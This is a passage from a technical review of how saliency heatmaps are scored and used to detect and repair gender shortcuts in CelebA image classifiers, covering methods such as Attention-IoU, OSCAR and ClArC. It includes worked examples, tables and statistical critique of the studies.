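A score can depend heavily on how negative values are handled. For the small network that called a man "not blond" only because of his beard, a signed heatmap for "blond" has a value of 2 at the hair and −6 at the chin. The hair's region share is 2/(−4) = −0.5 if the signs are kept, 1 if negative values are set to 0, and 2/8 = 0.25 if the signs are ignored. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning the colour values at each pixel into one positive number, and reported the best result for each heatmap method. They could tell which result was best because they knew where the evidence should be, but an auditor of a blond-hair classifier does not know this.

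Cedro and Chlebus propose scoring positive and negative values separately. Their Dual-Polarity Precision is the average of two fractions: the share of the positive score that lies inside the mask, and the share of the negative score that lies outside it. In the beard example, both fractions are 1. The network gets a perfect score despite using a shortcut because the measure treats evidence against blond hair as proper if it lies outside the hair, where this shortcut is.

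The before-and-after measures can also mislead when scores are negative. Sztukiewicz and colleagues found that the tie area had strongly negative relevance in photographs of smiling people with ties. If the score there rose from −2 to 0 because the altered network no longer used the tie, the average difference would be −2 and the fraction lower would be 0, and both would wrongly suggest that the alteration had failed.

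All the mask-based scores depend on the assumption that the legitimate evidence lies inside the chosen mask, which is only roughly true of faces. Eyebrows can help show a person's natural hair colour, and a smile changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth. Conversely, a hair mask includes length and style, which may be part of the shortcut.

A low score also doesn't show whether the fault is in the network or in the heatmap. Arras and colleagues used region share to grade heatmap methods. They generated pictures of simple objects on a plain background and had a network answer questions about them. Because they knew which objects were relevant, they treated a low share as a fault in the method. An auditor of a CelebA classifier trusts the method and treats a low share as a fault in the network. When Cedro and Chlebus found low scores on X-rays, they suggested that the small masks had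 lowered the scores and that the networks might be relying on cues outside the masks, but the scores alone could not show which was true.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, avoid heatmaps by hiding a region and measuring the network's response:

attribution = *M*(*x*) − *M*(*x* with the region hidden)

*M* is the predicted probability of a class, and the researchers average the difference over images that contain the feature. The method locates features automatically and chooses among seven ways of hiding them, including blurring and changing the colour. To check it on CelebA, the researchers instead blacked out features using hand-drawn masks and averaged the change over 100 images per feature. As with occlusion, the result depends on what replaces the hidden region. Covering the hair also hides its length and style as well as its colour, so a large fall in the probability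 of "blond" would not show which of them the network had used.

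## What have heatmaps shown about classifiers trained on CelebA?

Heatmaps of CelebA classifiers often highlight parts of the face that have little to do with the label. In some cases, this fits other evidence of a shortcut. In others, the highlighting had a different cause, or it stayed the same when researchers weakened the correlation that should have produced it.

### A check on birds

Before scoring faces, Serianni and colleagues tested Attention-IoU on Waterbirds, where the bird and the background, which serves as the shortcut, occupy separate parts of the image. The birds are cut-outs pasted onto backgrounds, so the researchers knew exactly which pixels showed the bird and could choose how often waterbirds appeared over water and landbirds over land. They varied this share from 50%, where the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, to 100%, where the background alone identifies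 it. In the test images, the share was always 50%.

As the share rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21, averaged over 20 trained networks. The mask score for the bird, which measures how well the heatmap matches the bird's outline, fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and the heatmaps put more weight on the background. A second type of network showed a very similar pattern.

The paper describes the two falls as almost exactly proportional, but worst-group accuracy lost 74% of its value and the mask score only 42%. The experiment does show that the score falls when a network relies more on the background. The size of the score is harder to interpret. A completely flat heatmap would score about 0.42 against a bird that covers 15% of the picture, so the most biased networks may have produced heatmaps that highlighted the bird little more than the background.

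### From birds to faces

For CelebA, the researchers trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on 70% of the photographs in CelebAMask-HQ. Each network apparently predicted all 40 labels at once. Seventeen labels had a matching outline, such as the mouth for lipstick. For each of these, the researchers compared the mask score with worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of that label and Male, and they found no strong link.

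The score isn't necessarily at fault. On Waterbirds they compared networks doing the same task with more or less bias, while on CelebA they compared tasks that differ in difficulty and in the size of the region. They also left out any group with less than 1% of the test images. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA as a whole, so they may have excluded the group in which blond-hair classifiers usually do worst.

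The pattern was clearer for the heatmap score, which compares an attribute's heatmap with the one for Male. Attributes that correlated more strongly with Male generally had heatmaps more like Male's. The researchers examined five attributes closely. The correlations in the table are absolute phi values calculated from the networks' predictions.

| Attribute | Correlation with Male | Heatmap score |
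|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The lowest score of any attribute was 0.63, for black hair, so 0.72 is near the bottom of the observed range. If one network predicts every label, its heatmaps for a photograph all come from the same feature maps with different weights, which may be why none of the scores is low.

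Lipstick is the most convincing case of a shortcut. Its heatmaps covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, in nearly the same proportions as the heatmaps for Male. Serianni and colleagues suggest that the strong correlation between lipstick and gender makes the network rely less on the mouth and more on signs of gender. The earlier experiment, in which covering the mouth hardly changed a lipstick classifier's score, supports this because it tested the output directly. Yet worst-group accuracy for lipstick was fairly high. The 1% rule may explain this too, if it removed the few men labelled as wearing lipstick.

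### Eyeglasses: two cues in the same place

Eyeglasses correlate only weakly with gender, but their heatmap score is 0.86, far above the score for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the heatmaps for glasses and gender overlapped because glasses sit over the eyes, and the eyes and eyebrows also help to distinguish men from women. The network could use different features in the same place, so a high score would not show that it was using gender to detect glasses.

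To test this, they trained new gender classifiers, some on photographs of people with glasses and others on photographs of people without. They reasoned that if the original networks used the same features for both labels, those features would still be useful for gender and the gender heatmaps would stay on the eyes. Among people with glasses, however, the heatmaps centred on the mouth and looked very different from those of the networks trained on people without glasses. The researchers concluded that glasses hide the features around the eyes that indicate gender, and that the high score came from two cues in the same place.

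The experiment is good evidence that the gender classifier was not simply detecting glasses. It is weaker evidence about whether the eyeglasses classifier used signs of gender around the eyes, because all the retrained networks predicted gender. Training eyeglasses classifiers on men and women separately would test that more directly. The two training sets also differed greatly in size. If glasses are as common in CelebAMask-HQ as in CelebA's test images, about 1,400 of the 21,000 training photographs show them.

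Even so, the innocent explanation seems much more likely. The networks detected glasses more reliably than any other attribute, with an average precision of 0.998 after adjusting for how common each attribute is, so using gender as well would have helped little.

### Moustaches and the value of separate groups

Nearly everyone with a moustache has the Male label, but people without one are divided fairly evenly between men and women. The phi coefficient between the two labels is therefore only moderate, even though almost no women are labelled as having a moustache.

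The average heatmap score was 0.90, but when Serianni and colleagues calculated it separately for three groups, it was 0.94 for women, 0.84 for men with a moustache and 0.82 for men without one. They concluded that the network relied heavily on gender when classifying women as having no moustache, and less so when classifying men.

But bare skin above a woman's lip is evidence both that she has no moustache and that she is not a man, so a network could produce similar heatmaps for moustache and gender without inferring one from the other. Even if it did infer "no moustache" from gender, this would be a shortcut only in a weak sense, because the inference would rarely fail outside CelebA.

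The same breakdown would be more useful for blond hair, because a network that relies on gender should make most of its errors on blond men and non-blond women. Serianni and colleagues give only the overall score for that label.

### Why did the blond hair score stay flat?

Blond hair and wavy hair are useful to compare because both labels concern the hair and correlate about equally with gender. The heatmaps for both put more weight on the hair than the heatmaps for Male did, and the increase was larger for blond hair. But the blond hair heatmaps also kept more weight around the eyes than the wavy hair heatmaps did, which helps explain blond hair's higher heatmap score.

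Serianni and colleagues then resampled the training data to vary phi between −0.5 and −0.1. If the correlation in the data made the heatmaps resemble those for Male, the resemblance should weaken as phi approached zero. They tested for this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of results. Tau is 1 if the result with the stronger correlation has the higher heatmap score in every pair, −1 if it has the lower score in every pair, and about 0 if there is no consistent order.

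For wavy hair, tau was 0.785, so about 89% of the pairs were in the expected order. For blond hair, tau was 0.007, so about half were. Serianni and colleagues took this as a sign of a hidden confounder, something related to both blond hair and gender that has no label in CelebA. In their conference slides, they describe it as distinct from the Male attribute.

Other researchers have proposed candidates. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) report in *Decompose-and-Compose* that hair volume correlates with the blond label. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) uses saliency maps to identify the visible area of hair as a possible bias, but acknowledges that CelebA has no labels or outlines of that area to check the finding against. CelebAMask-HQ does outline the hair, so researchers could now measure the area directly. Both candidates lie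 in the hair itself, so neither easily explains the extra weight around the eyes.

The flat score could have explanations other than a hidden confounder. Some of the weight around the eyes may come from the eyebrows, whose colour is legitimate evidence of hair colour. That evidence would be equally useful at every value of phi, so it could keep the score steady.

The score also cannot detect differences in colour because, as Serianni and colleagues acknowledge, a heatmap shows only where the evidence is, not its colour, shape or texture. Suppose a network trained at a phi of −0.5 uses long hair as a sign that someone is a woman and therefore more likely to be blond, while a network trained at −0.1 uses only hair colour. Only the first network uses the shortcut, but both heatmaps highlight the hair, so the score may not change.

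One possible reason the wavy hair score did change is that wavy hair is harder to recognise. The networks' adjusted average precision was 0.80 for wavy hair and 0.96 for blond hair, and the wavy hair labels are much less consistent. When the hair itself provides weak evidence, signs of gender in the face improve a network's predictions more, and the network may use them less as the correlation weakens. Hair colour is easier to recognise, so these signs are less useful for predicting it at any of these correlations.

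We also don't know whether the resampled blond-hair networks differed in how much they used gender, because Serianni and colleagues report their heatmap scores but not their worst-group accuracies. If reliance on gender stayed about the same, a flat score was the correct result. Phi also varied only over a narrow range and never reached zero. Achara and colleagues tested a much wider range and found that their maps moved from the lower face towards the hair as the correlation weakened.

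A change in the heatmaps of the few blond men would also have barely affected the average score.

Methods that rebalance the data or improve group accuracy greatly raise worst-group accuracy on blond hair, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment. Serianni and colleagues predict that such methods might work poorly on this attribute because the bias comes from the hidden confounder, but that confounder, if it exists, doesn't prevent a large improvement.

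### Hair and face in the groups that break the correlation

Marani and colleagues applied their thresholded overlap score to a network trained in the ordinary way to detect blond hair, separating images that fit the correlation from images that break it. In those that break it, such as images of blond men, the heatmaps overlapped much more with the face than with the hair.

This is what we would expect from a network that relies on gender, and ordinary training left a similar network with a worst-group accuracy of only 47.0%. But the researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 by eye, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a heatmap has values of 0.6 on the left and right hair, 1 on the eyes and 0.2 on the mouth:

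| Threshold | Parts kept | Overlap with hair | Overlap with face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Eyes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Left hair, right hair, eyes | 0.67 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the network appears to use the face, and at 0.5 the hair, although the heatmap's total score is split equally between them. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) avoids choosing a single threshold by calculating the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the resulting curve. In this example, the area is about 0.34 for the hair and 0.35 for the face, which correctly shows almost no difference.

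A second weakness is the lack of a reference model. Men often have less visible hair than women, and a coarse Grad-CAM map can extend from short hair onto the forehead. A network trained on balanced data might therefore also produce heatmaps that overlap more with the face when it classifies blond men. Without such a network for comparison, we can't tell how much of the overlap comes from the biased training.

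Marani and colleagues say their result confirms that heatmaps of biased networks tend to focus on shortcuts. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that this depends on the dataset. They compared the average scores that a variant of Grad-CAM gave to the relevant and misleading parts of the image. In Waterbirds, the bird scored higher than the background. In Dominoes, which combines a photograph of an object with a handwritten digit, the misleading digit scored higher than the object. These tendencies were stronger in images that the network classified confidently and correctly.

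Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues used this finding to repair networks. Their method hides the lowest-scoring parts of an image step by step until the network's loss rises sharply, then treats what is left as the evidence necessary for the prediction. It pastes that part onto the low-scoring parts of an image from the other class and retrains the network's last layer on the combined pictures. The researchers tried assuming that the high-scoring part is the proper evidence, and also that it is the shortcut. On CelebA, the first assumption gave better worst-group accuracy on the validation images. The finished method reached 81.9% on the test images.

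The two studies can both be right. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues selected low-loss images, most of which fit the correlation between hair colour and gender, while Marani and colleagues found the shift to the face in images that break it. A network may use hair colour for most people but misclassify the exceptions, where signs of gender conflict with hair colour. If so, an average heatmap over ordinary CelebA photographs could highlight mostly hair, and a reader could miss the shortcut.

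### Do heatmaps help to find the failing groups?

An auditor who doesn't know which groups a classifier fails on could use software to look for them. Marani and colleagues tested whether heatmaps improve three such programs. DOMINO uses CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, to find clusters of similar images with similar errors. FACTS does much the same after training the classifier in a way that exaggerates its bias. Bias-to-Text writes captions for the misclassified images and extracts keywords from them.

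The researchers removed the parts of each picture with low heatmap scores before giving it to these programs. They measured success by the share of the top ten images in each discovered group that really belonged to the group in question:

| Program | CelebA, whole pictures | CelebA, with heatmaps | Waterbirds, whole pictures | Waterbirds, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 87% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
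| Bias-to-Text | 64% | 70% | 92% | 97% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The heatmaps helped slightly or made no difference. On versions of a third dataset, NICO++, they improved FACTS by 4 to 6 percentage points and DOMINO by less than 2. The results don't include margins of error, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

Marani and colleagues also used the discovered keywords to divide CelebA into groups and trained a new network to do well on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 87.8% with the original Bias-to-Text and 91.0% with the heatmap version. If blond men were the worst group in both cases, the difference is about six of the 180 blond men in the test set. Training with CelebA's own gender labels gave 88.4%. Groups guessed from keywords are unlikely to be better than the true ones, so a difference of this size may be mostly noise.

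These gains don't show that the heatmaps found the shortcut. Cropping a portrait to the face could make gender easier for CLIP or a captioning program to detect, whether or not the classifier used the face. A control that cropped every picture to the face without using the classifier's heatmap would distinguish between the two explanations.

Delzer and Bender had less success finding the gender groups from heatmaps alone. They applied Spectral Relevance Analysis, the clustering method that had exposed the aeroplane shortcut, to their small blond-hair dataset. They tried several layers of the network and four clustering algorithms, and also sorted the heatmaps by hand. None of this produced usable gender groups, and the heatmaps often clustered by background colour instead.

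Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their sample, so the clusters may have revealed a real but unintended shortcut. Such accidents were likely because each small group had only ten images in the training and validation sets combined. The same method separated the groups almost perfectly in artificial images where the misleading cue was background brightness. An auditor who didn't already suspect a gender shortcut would probably have missed it in the face images.

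### Repairing a smile classifier

Sztukiewicz and colleagues studied whether heatmaps change when researchers try to repair a biased classifier. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise smiling on training sets in which the correlation (phi) between smiling and wearing a necktie ranged from 0 to 0.8. They then applied five repair methods.

To measure bias, they compared people with and without ties. They calculated the gap in the share of smiles correctly detected, and the gap in the share of unsmiling people wrongly labelled as smiling. The larger of these gaps is the equalised odds difference:

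equalised odds difference = max(|TPR(tie) − TPR(no tie)|, |FPR(tie) − FPR(no tie)|)

TPR is the rate of correct detections and FPR the rate of false alarms. If a network detects 90% of smiles with a tie and 70% without, and has false alarm rates of 15% and 10%, the difference is 0.2.

One repair method, threshold adjustment, changes only the cut-off above which the network's output counts as "smiling". Two others fine-tune the network with an adversary, an additional network whose feedback pushes the classifier towards fairer predictions. The remaining two, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC, are meant to remove the concept of a tie. Both first find a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes images with ties from images without them. A-ClArC then adds a component along this direction to examples during retraining, so that it no longer distinguishes the classes. RR-ClArC penalises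 the network when its output is sensitive to changes in that direction.

Before repair, the average heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation put considerable weight on the tie area, especially for unsmiling people with ties. The weight changed as follows:

| Repair | Change in the average heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Threshold adjustment | None |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, both versions | Modest fall in the tie area, similar pattern overall |
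| A-ClArC | Less weight on the tie area in all four groups |
| RR-ClArC | Almost no weight left on the tie area in three of the four groups |

The exception for RR-ClArC was unsmiling people with ties, the group whose heatmaps had shown the problem most clearly. Averaging over all groups would make this repair look more complete than it was.

Adversarial fine-tuning looked better in the numerical scores than in the heatmap images. One version had the lowest equalised odds difference of all the methods and also did very well on the heatmap scores. Heatmap values in the tie area fell by only around 0.01 per pixel or less. A fall that small can be statistically consistent across many photographs and still be hard to see in an average map. Sztukiewicz and colleagues reached the same conclusions with Integrated Gradients, and with hats in place of ties.

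In smiling people with ties, the tie area has negative relevance, which the researchers interpret as the tie counting against a smile. This is puzzling because a positive phi means that ties and smiles went together in training, so we would expect a tie to count in favour. The paper doesn't explain this. The collar and neck inside the rectangle may have contributed some of the negative score. It is harder to say what a repair has removed without knowing why the area had negative relevance in the original network.

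### What a fainter necktie means

Adjusting the threshold left the heatmaps unchanged because a heatmap explains the network's output, and the threshold is applied only after the network has calculated that output. If the output for a photograph is 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the answer from "smiling" to "not smiling", but the output is still 0.6. A new threshold can therefore make error rates more equal while the network uses ties exactly as before.

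This limits the researchers' conclusion that fairness and heatmaps are linked in both directions. Retraining can change both, but a classifier's answers can also become fairer without its heatmaps changing. If someone has adjusted the threshold, equal error rates are therefore weak evidence that the shortcut is gone.

A fainter tie in the heatmap is better evidence that the network relies less on ties when the gap in error rates also shrinks, as it did with both kinds of concept removal. The evidence is still incomplete because RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to the tie direction, and many heatmap methods measure a closely related kind of sensitivity, so a fainter tie is partly what the training aimed for. The network might also have switched to a cue outside the rectangle, such as a beard.

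*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the 2019 paper that introduced this family of methods, gives a similar example from Adience, another face dataset, where a gender classifier relied partly on shirt collars. The paper reports that the correction reduced the collar's relevance but lowered overall accuracy too. Both concept removal methods also reduced accuracy in the necktie study, so removing a cue does not necessarily give a classifier a better rule.

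In the necktie study, the equalised odds difference still rose with phi after every repair. The strength of the original correlation continued to affect the networks' errors, so at least some of the bias remained. Delzer and Bender also found large remaining failures when they tested concept removal on their small CelebA sets. They used RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, a related method that suppresses the unwanted direction inside the network. In the "both classes" sets, the cue was skewed in opposite directions in the two classes. In the "one class" sets, it was skewed only among the smiling or blond people. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

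| Task and misleading cue | Before repair | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and watermark, both classes | 7.3% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| Smiling and watermark, one class | 1.0% | 14.3% | 65.4% |
| Blond hair and gender, both classes | 38.2% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Blond hair and gender, one class | 40.6% | 55.8% | 66.1% |

Worst-group accuracy improved in every case, but even the best result left a third of the worst group misclassified. Some of these errors may occur because the small groups contain so few images. A single direction may also describe gender poorly. P-ClArC barely helped with gender when both classes were skewed, but it raised worst-group accuracy by 20 percentage points for the simpler watermark.

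## Does comparison with a balanced model and a gender model isolate the shortcut?

A heatmap that extends from the hair onto the face could reflect a gender shortcut, the colour of the eyebrows or the coarseness of Grad-CAM. OSCAR, the method of Achara and colleagues, is designed to distinguish these explanations by comparing heatmaps from the audited model, a balanced reference model and a gender model. Eyebrow colour and Grad-CAM's coarseness should affect the audited and reference models' heatmaps alike, but a gender shortcut should make only the audited model's heatmaps more like the gender model's.

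### How OSCAR works

OSCAR stands for Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations. It has six steps:

1. Train the audited model on biased data, the reference model on roughly balanced data, and the gender model on the same photographs as the reference model.
2. Make a heatmap from each model for every test photograph, explaining the answer that the model gave.
3. Divide the photographs into regions that don't overlap, and average the heatmap's values within each region.
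4. Rank the regions within each photograph, giving 1 to the region with the highest average.
5. Take each region's median rank over all the test photographs, which leaves one list of ranks per model.
6. Calculate how closely the audited and gender models' ranks agree once the reference model's ranks have been taken into account.

The gender model must be trained on balanced photographs because hair colour strongly predicts gender in the biased ones. A gender model trained on the biased photographs might highlight the hair, and the audited model's saliency maps would then resemble its maps even if the audited model were correctly using hair to classify hair colour.

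Ranking regions by score removes differences in the overall strength of the maps, which can vary between networks for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. It also discards useful information about the gaps between scores, since a region gets the same rank whether it scores slightly or far above the next one. Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0, so many regions may tie, and always breaking ties from left to right would make any two models look more alike than they are.

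The last step uses a partial correlation. A straight line predicts the audited model's ranks from the reference model's, and a second line does the same for the gender model's ranks. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between what the two lines leave unexplained. If *e*(*r*) is the audited model's leftover in region *r* and *g*(*r*) is the gender model's, then:

partial correlation = Σ *e*(*r*)*g*(*r*) / √[Σ *e*(*r*)² × Σ *g*(*r*)²]

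Suppose there are only five regions, with these median ranks:

| Region | Reference rank | Audited rank | Gender rank | Audited leftover | Gender leftover | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Eyes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.41 |
| Jaw | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.14 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.30 |

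The line for the audited model is 2.4 + 0.2 × the reference rank. This gives a predicted rank of 3 for the mouth, but the actual rank is 1, so the leftover is −2. The products of the two models' leftovers add up to 8.8, and the squared leftovers add up to 9.6 for the audited model and 9.9 for the gender model. The partial correlation is 8.8/√(9.6 × 9.9), or about 0.90. The audited model ranks the mouth and jaw higher than the reference model does, and these are also the gender model's top regions.

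The regions' contributions in the last column add up to the 0.90, apart from rounding. Achara and colleagues map these contributions to show where the shortcut lies. But a region also contributes when both models rank it lower than the lines predict. In the example, the background makes the second-largest contribution although all three models rank it last.

The formula also doesn't measure how much the audited model differs from the reference model. Suppose another audited model ranks the regions as the reference model does but swaps the two least important, the jaw and the background. Its partial correlation with the gender model is −0.67. A partial correlation near 1 or −1 shows that the difference between two models has a consistent direction, but the difference may be tiny.

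### Results on faces, X-rays and brain scans

On CelebA, Achara and colleagues first tested the extreme split with only 25 discordant images per group. They used Grad-CAM and divided the photographs both into square blocks and into irregular regions that follow the photographs' average edges. They ran similar tests on chest X-rays, where the target was fluid around the lungs, and on brain scans, where it was Alzheimer's disease. The protected attribute in both was the patient's sex. The ranges in the table cover the different ways of dividing the images.

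| Images | Network | Partial correlation | Accuracy of the gender or sex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 98.0% |
| CelebA | InceptionV3 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 97.8% |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 0.90 to 0.92 | 92.4% |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 88.6% |
| Brain scans | 3D ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 79.3% |

The choice of regions made little difference. The partial correlation on CelebA also stayed stable for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 when the researchers repeated the training from 100 random starting points per network. When they applied layer-wise relevance propagation to another network, VGG16, the audited and gender models' maps both emphasised the face, while the reference model's emphasised the hair. A gender shortcut should produce this pattern, which doesn't depend on Grad-CAM or on the ranking method.

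The size of the partial correlation is hard to interpret. It was 0.89 on brain scans, even though biased training lowered worst-group accuracy less there than on faces or X-rays, and the sex model was wrong about a fifth of the time.

The partial correlation fell as the researchers raised the share of discordant images in the training set to 40%. On X-rays it mostly moved towards zero, but on CelebA it went from strongly positive to negative. The maps of regional contributions for CelebA highlighted the lower face at first and more of the hair later. These maps show where the audited and gender models' ranks agree or disagree, so a bright area at the hair doesn't necessarily mean the classifier had gone back to using hair.

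Achara and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and X-rays to the kind of shortcut. They suggest that signs of gender occupy particular parts of a face, so a network can use other parts instead, whereas signs of sex in an X-ray, such as the shadow of breast tissue, spread over much of the image. They acknowledge that this is a human explanation and may not describe how the networks work.

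### Damping the suspect regions

If the maps locate a shortcut, weakening the network's features at those places should reduce its errors on the rare groups. Achara and colleagues tried this without retraining the network. They took the map of contributions to agreement with the gender model and subtracted the corresponding map for the reference model. Positive values in the result mark suspected shortcut regions, and negative values mark regions that belong to the task. They scaled the values *w* to lie between −1 and 1, and multiplied the features at each place by:

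1 − *sw*

The strength *s* can differ between positive and negative values. A shortcut region with *w* = 0.5 keeps half its weight when *s* = 1, but its weight becomes −1 when *s* = 4, so evidence that had counted for "blond" now counts against it. The researchers intended the method to allow such reversals.

As a control, they moved the values of each map to other places at least half the map's width away, in ten different ways. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

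| Images and network | Before | After damping | With displaced maps (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% ± 19.8 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% ± 10.9 |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% ± 15.0 |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% ± 11.5 |

The strong CelebA result for ResNet-50 is the best evidence that OSCAR's regions affect the network's predictions. For InceptionV3, the result is only one standard deviation above the average for displaced maps, so the regions' exact location may have mattered little. On X-rays, damping achieved almost nothing.

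Even the large gain needs qualification. The researchers chose the strengths using three quarters of the balanced test set, including its labels, and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, rotating the quarters. This avoids testing on the images used for tuning, but it gives the method information that an auditor may not have. Reversing the gender cue would also raise accuracy on blond men and non-blond women without making the network ignore gender. Any map that strengthened the top of the picture and weakened the bottom might have worked as well, because the hair is mostly at the top, so a hand-drawn map of that kind would have been a useful control.

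### Does the same place mean the same evidence?

The eyeglasses experiment by Serianni and colleagues showed that two classifiers can highlight the eyes for different reasons. OSCAR partly addresses this problem. If the lower face contained good evidence of hair colour, the reference model should use it too, and the partial correlation would discount that shared use, leaving the weight that biased training added.

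That extra weight could still have more than one cause. OSCAR's regions are fixed places in the picture rather than parts of the face. Long hair can fall beside the jaw, so an audited model that highlights this area may be detecting a beard, a jawline, or the length or colour of the hair. Nearly all the blond people in the biased set are women, and many of them probably have long hair. A network trained on them could therefore learn to detect blond hair lower in the picture. The gender model may use the same regions because long hair is a sign of gender.

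OSCAR could also make the opposite error and, like other heatmap scores, miss a classifier's switch from hair colour to hair length within the same region.

Each heatmap explains the answer that its own model gave, so when the audited and reference models disagree, their maps show evidence for opposite answers. The biased model makes many errors on a balanced test set, so part of the difference in ranks may come from these disagreements. Comparing only photographs on which the two models agree would remove this effect, but also many of the cases where the shortcut matters most.

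### How much depends on the reference model?

The reference model learned from data with a phi of about −0.15, so it may use gender a little. Removing its ranks would then take out part of the shortcut along with the legitimate evidence, so OSCAR would tend to understate the audited model's reliance on gender. This hardly matters for the extreme split, where phi is −0.99 and the two models behave very differently.

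It matters more at the other end of the series. The last step calls for 2,000 blond men, but only 1,374 were available for training. If Achara and colleagues simply used all of them, phi at that step was about −0.29 instead of the intended −0.2. Either way, the audited model's training data were still slightly more biased than the reference model's, so the partial correlation should have been near zero or slightly above it, but it was negative.

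Achara and colleagues call this counter-alignment and interpret it as the audited model shifting away from the gender regions. A simpler explanation is that the two models had become so similar that only small differences remained, which can produce a large correlation of either sign, as in the five-region example. The researchers could test this by replacing the audited model with a second reference model, trained on the same balanced data from a different starting point. Repeating this with many such models would show the range of values OSCAR gives when the models do not differ in bias.

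Comparison with a balanced model also can't separate the effect of bias from the effect of having few blond men in the training data. The balanced model was trained on many more blond men than the most biased model was, and it may highlight their hair more because it learned to recognise short blond hair.

### Do the p-values allow for neighbouring regions?

Achara and colleagues tested each partial correlation by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often a shuffle gave an equally strong correlation. This treats every arrangement of the regions as equally likely, but heatmaps are smooth. The ResNet-50 Grad-CAM map has only 49 values, which software stretches over the whole photograph. The researchers divided the photograph into 256 regions, so several neighbouring regions drew on the same few values. Shuffling scatters these neighbours and creates patchy maps that Grad-CAM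 cannot produce.

Researchers face the same problem when they compare brain maps. *Cortical structural differences in major depressive disorder* describes the result of randomly shuffling locations as an unrealistically lenient comparison. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* that ignoring the similarity of neighbouring places can produce too many false positives, and sometimes false negatives.

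A partial correlation is significant at the 5% level beyond roughly ±0.12 with 256 independent regions, ±0.28 with 49, and ±0.67 if smoothness leaves the equivalent of only ten. The correlations of 0.85 to 0.97 on the extreme CelebA split exceed all three limits. The weaker values later in the series might not, so the p-values are a poor guide to where the shortcut disappears.

Wang and colleagues compare three tests that preserve the smoothness of maps. The spin test rotates one map over the surface of the brain, a rotation with no obvious equivalent for a flat photograph. BrainSMASH generates artificial maps as smooth as the real one, and researchers could adapt it to faces. SPICE compares the agreement between two maps of the same person with the agreement between maps of randomly paired people. For CelebA, researchers would pair the audited model's heatmap of one photograph with the gender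 model's heatmap of another. If these heatmaps agreed as strongly as two heatmaps of the same photograph, the agreement would come from the general layout of faces and not from cues in the particular photograph.

Achara and colleagues also resampled the test photographs 10,000 times to calculate confidence intervals. These intervals account for the choice of photographs but not for the smoothness of the maps.

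### Why did the other blond hair score stay flat?

OSCAR's correlation changed greatly as the bias weakened, while the heatmap score of Serianni and colleagues for blond hair did not change at all. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Serianni and colleagues | Achara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range of phi | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.99 to between −0.3 and −0.2 |
| Measure | Direct similarity of the blond hair and Male heatmaps | Agreement of ranks beyond what the reference model predicts |
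| Source of the gender heatmap | Apparently the same network | A separate network |
| Photographs scored | Validation images in roughly CelebA's natural proportions | Equal numbers from each group |

The range of bias levels is probably the most important difference. Gender alone is almost enough to classify the training images in the extreme split, but it is a poor predictor in sets close to CelebA's natural proportions, like those of Serianni and colleagues. Only the last two steps of the OSCAR series fall within that range, so much of OSCAR's change came from levels of bias that Serianni and colleagues did not test.

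The measures also respond to different things. Direct similarity includes everything that makes two face heatmaps alike, such as a dark background or a focus on the middle of the picture, so it could hide a small shift towards the gender regions. OSCAR first removes much of this shared similarity, then magnifies what is left. Achara and colleagues also calculated a direct correlation between the audited and gender models' ranks, without the reference model. It responded less to changes in the training data than the partial correlation did, though it did vary on CelebA. The choice of measure can therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

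The study by Serianni and colleagues seems to use one network to predict both blond hair and Male. Such a network must learn signs of gender however strongly the two labels are correlated, which may keep its heatmaps for the two labels similar even when the blond hair output uses gender less. OSCAR's audited model has only one task, so it can ignore signs of gender when they stop being useful.

The two findings are compatible because a strong artificial bias moves the heatmaps towards the gender regions, while a change within the milder range near CelebA's natural correlation may not move them enough to detect. This is a further reason to doubt that the flat score reveals a hidden confounder. Calculating both scores and worst-group accuracy on the same series of networks would settle much of the question.

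### Looking at each photograph separately

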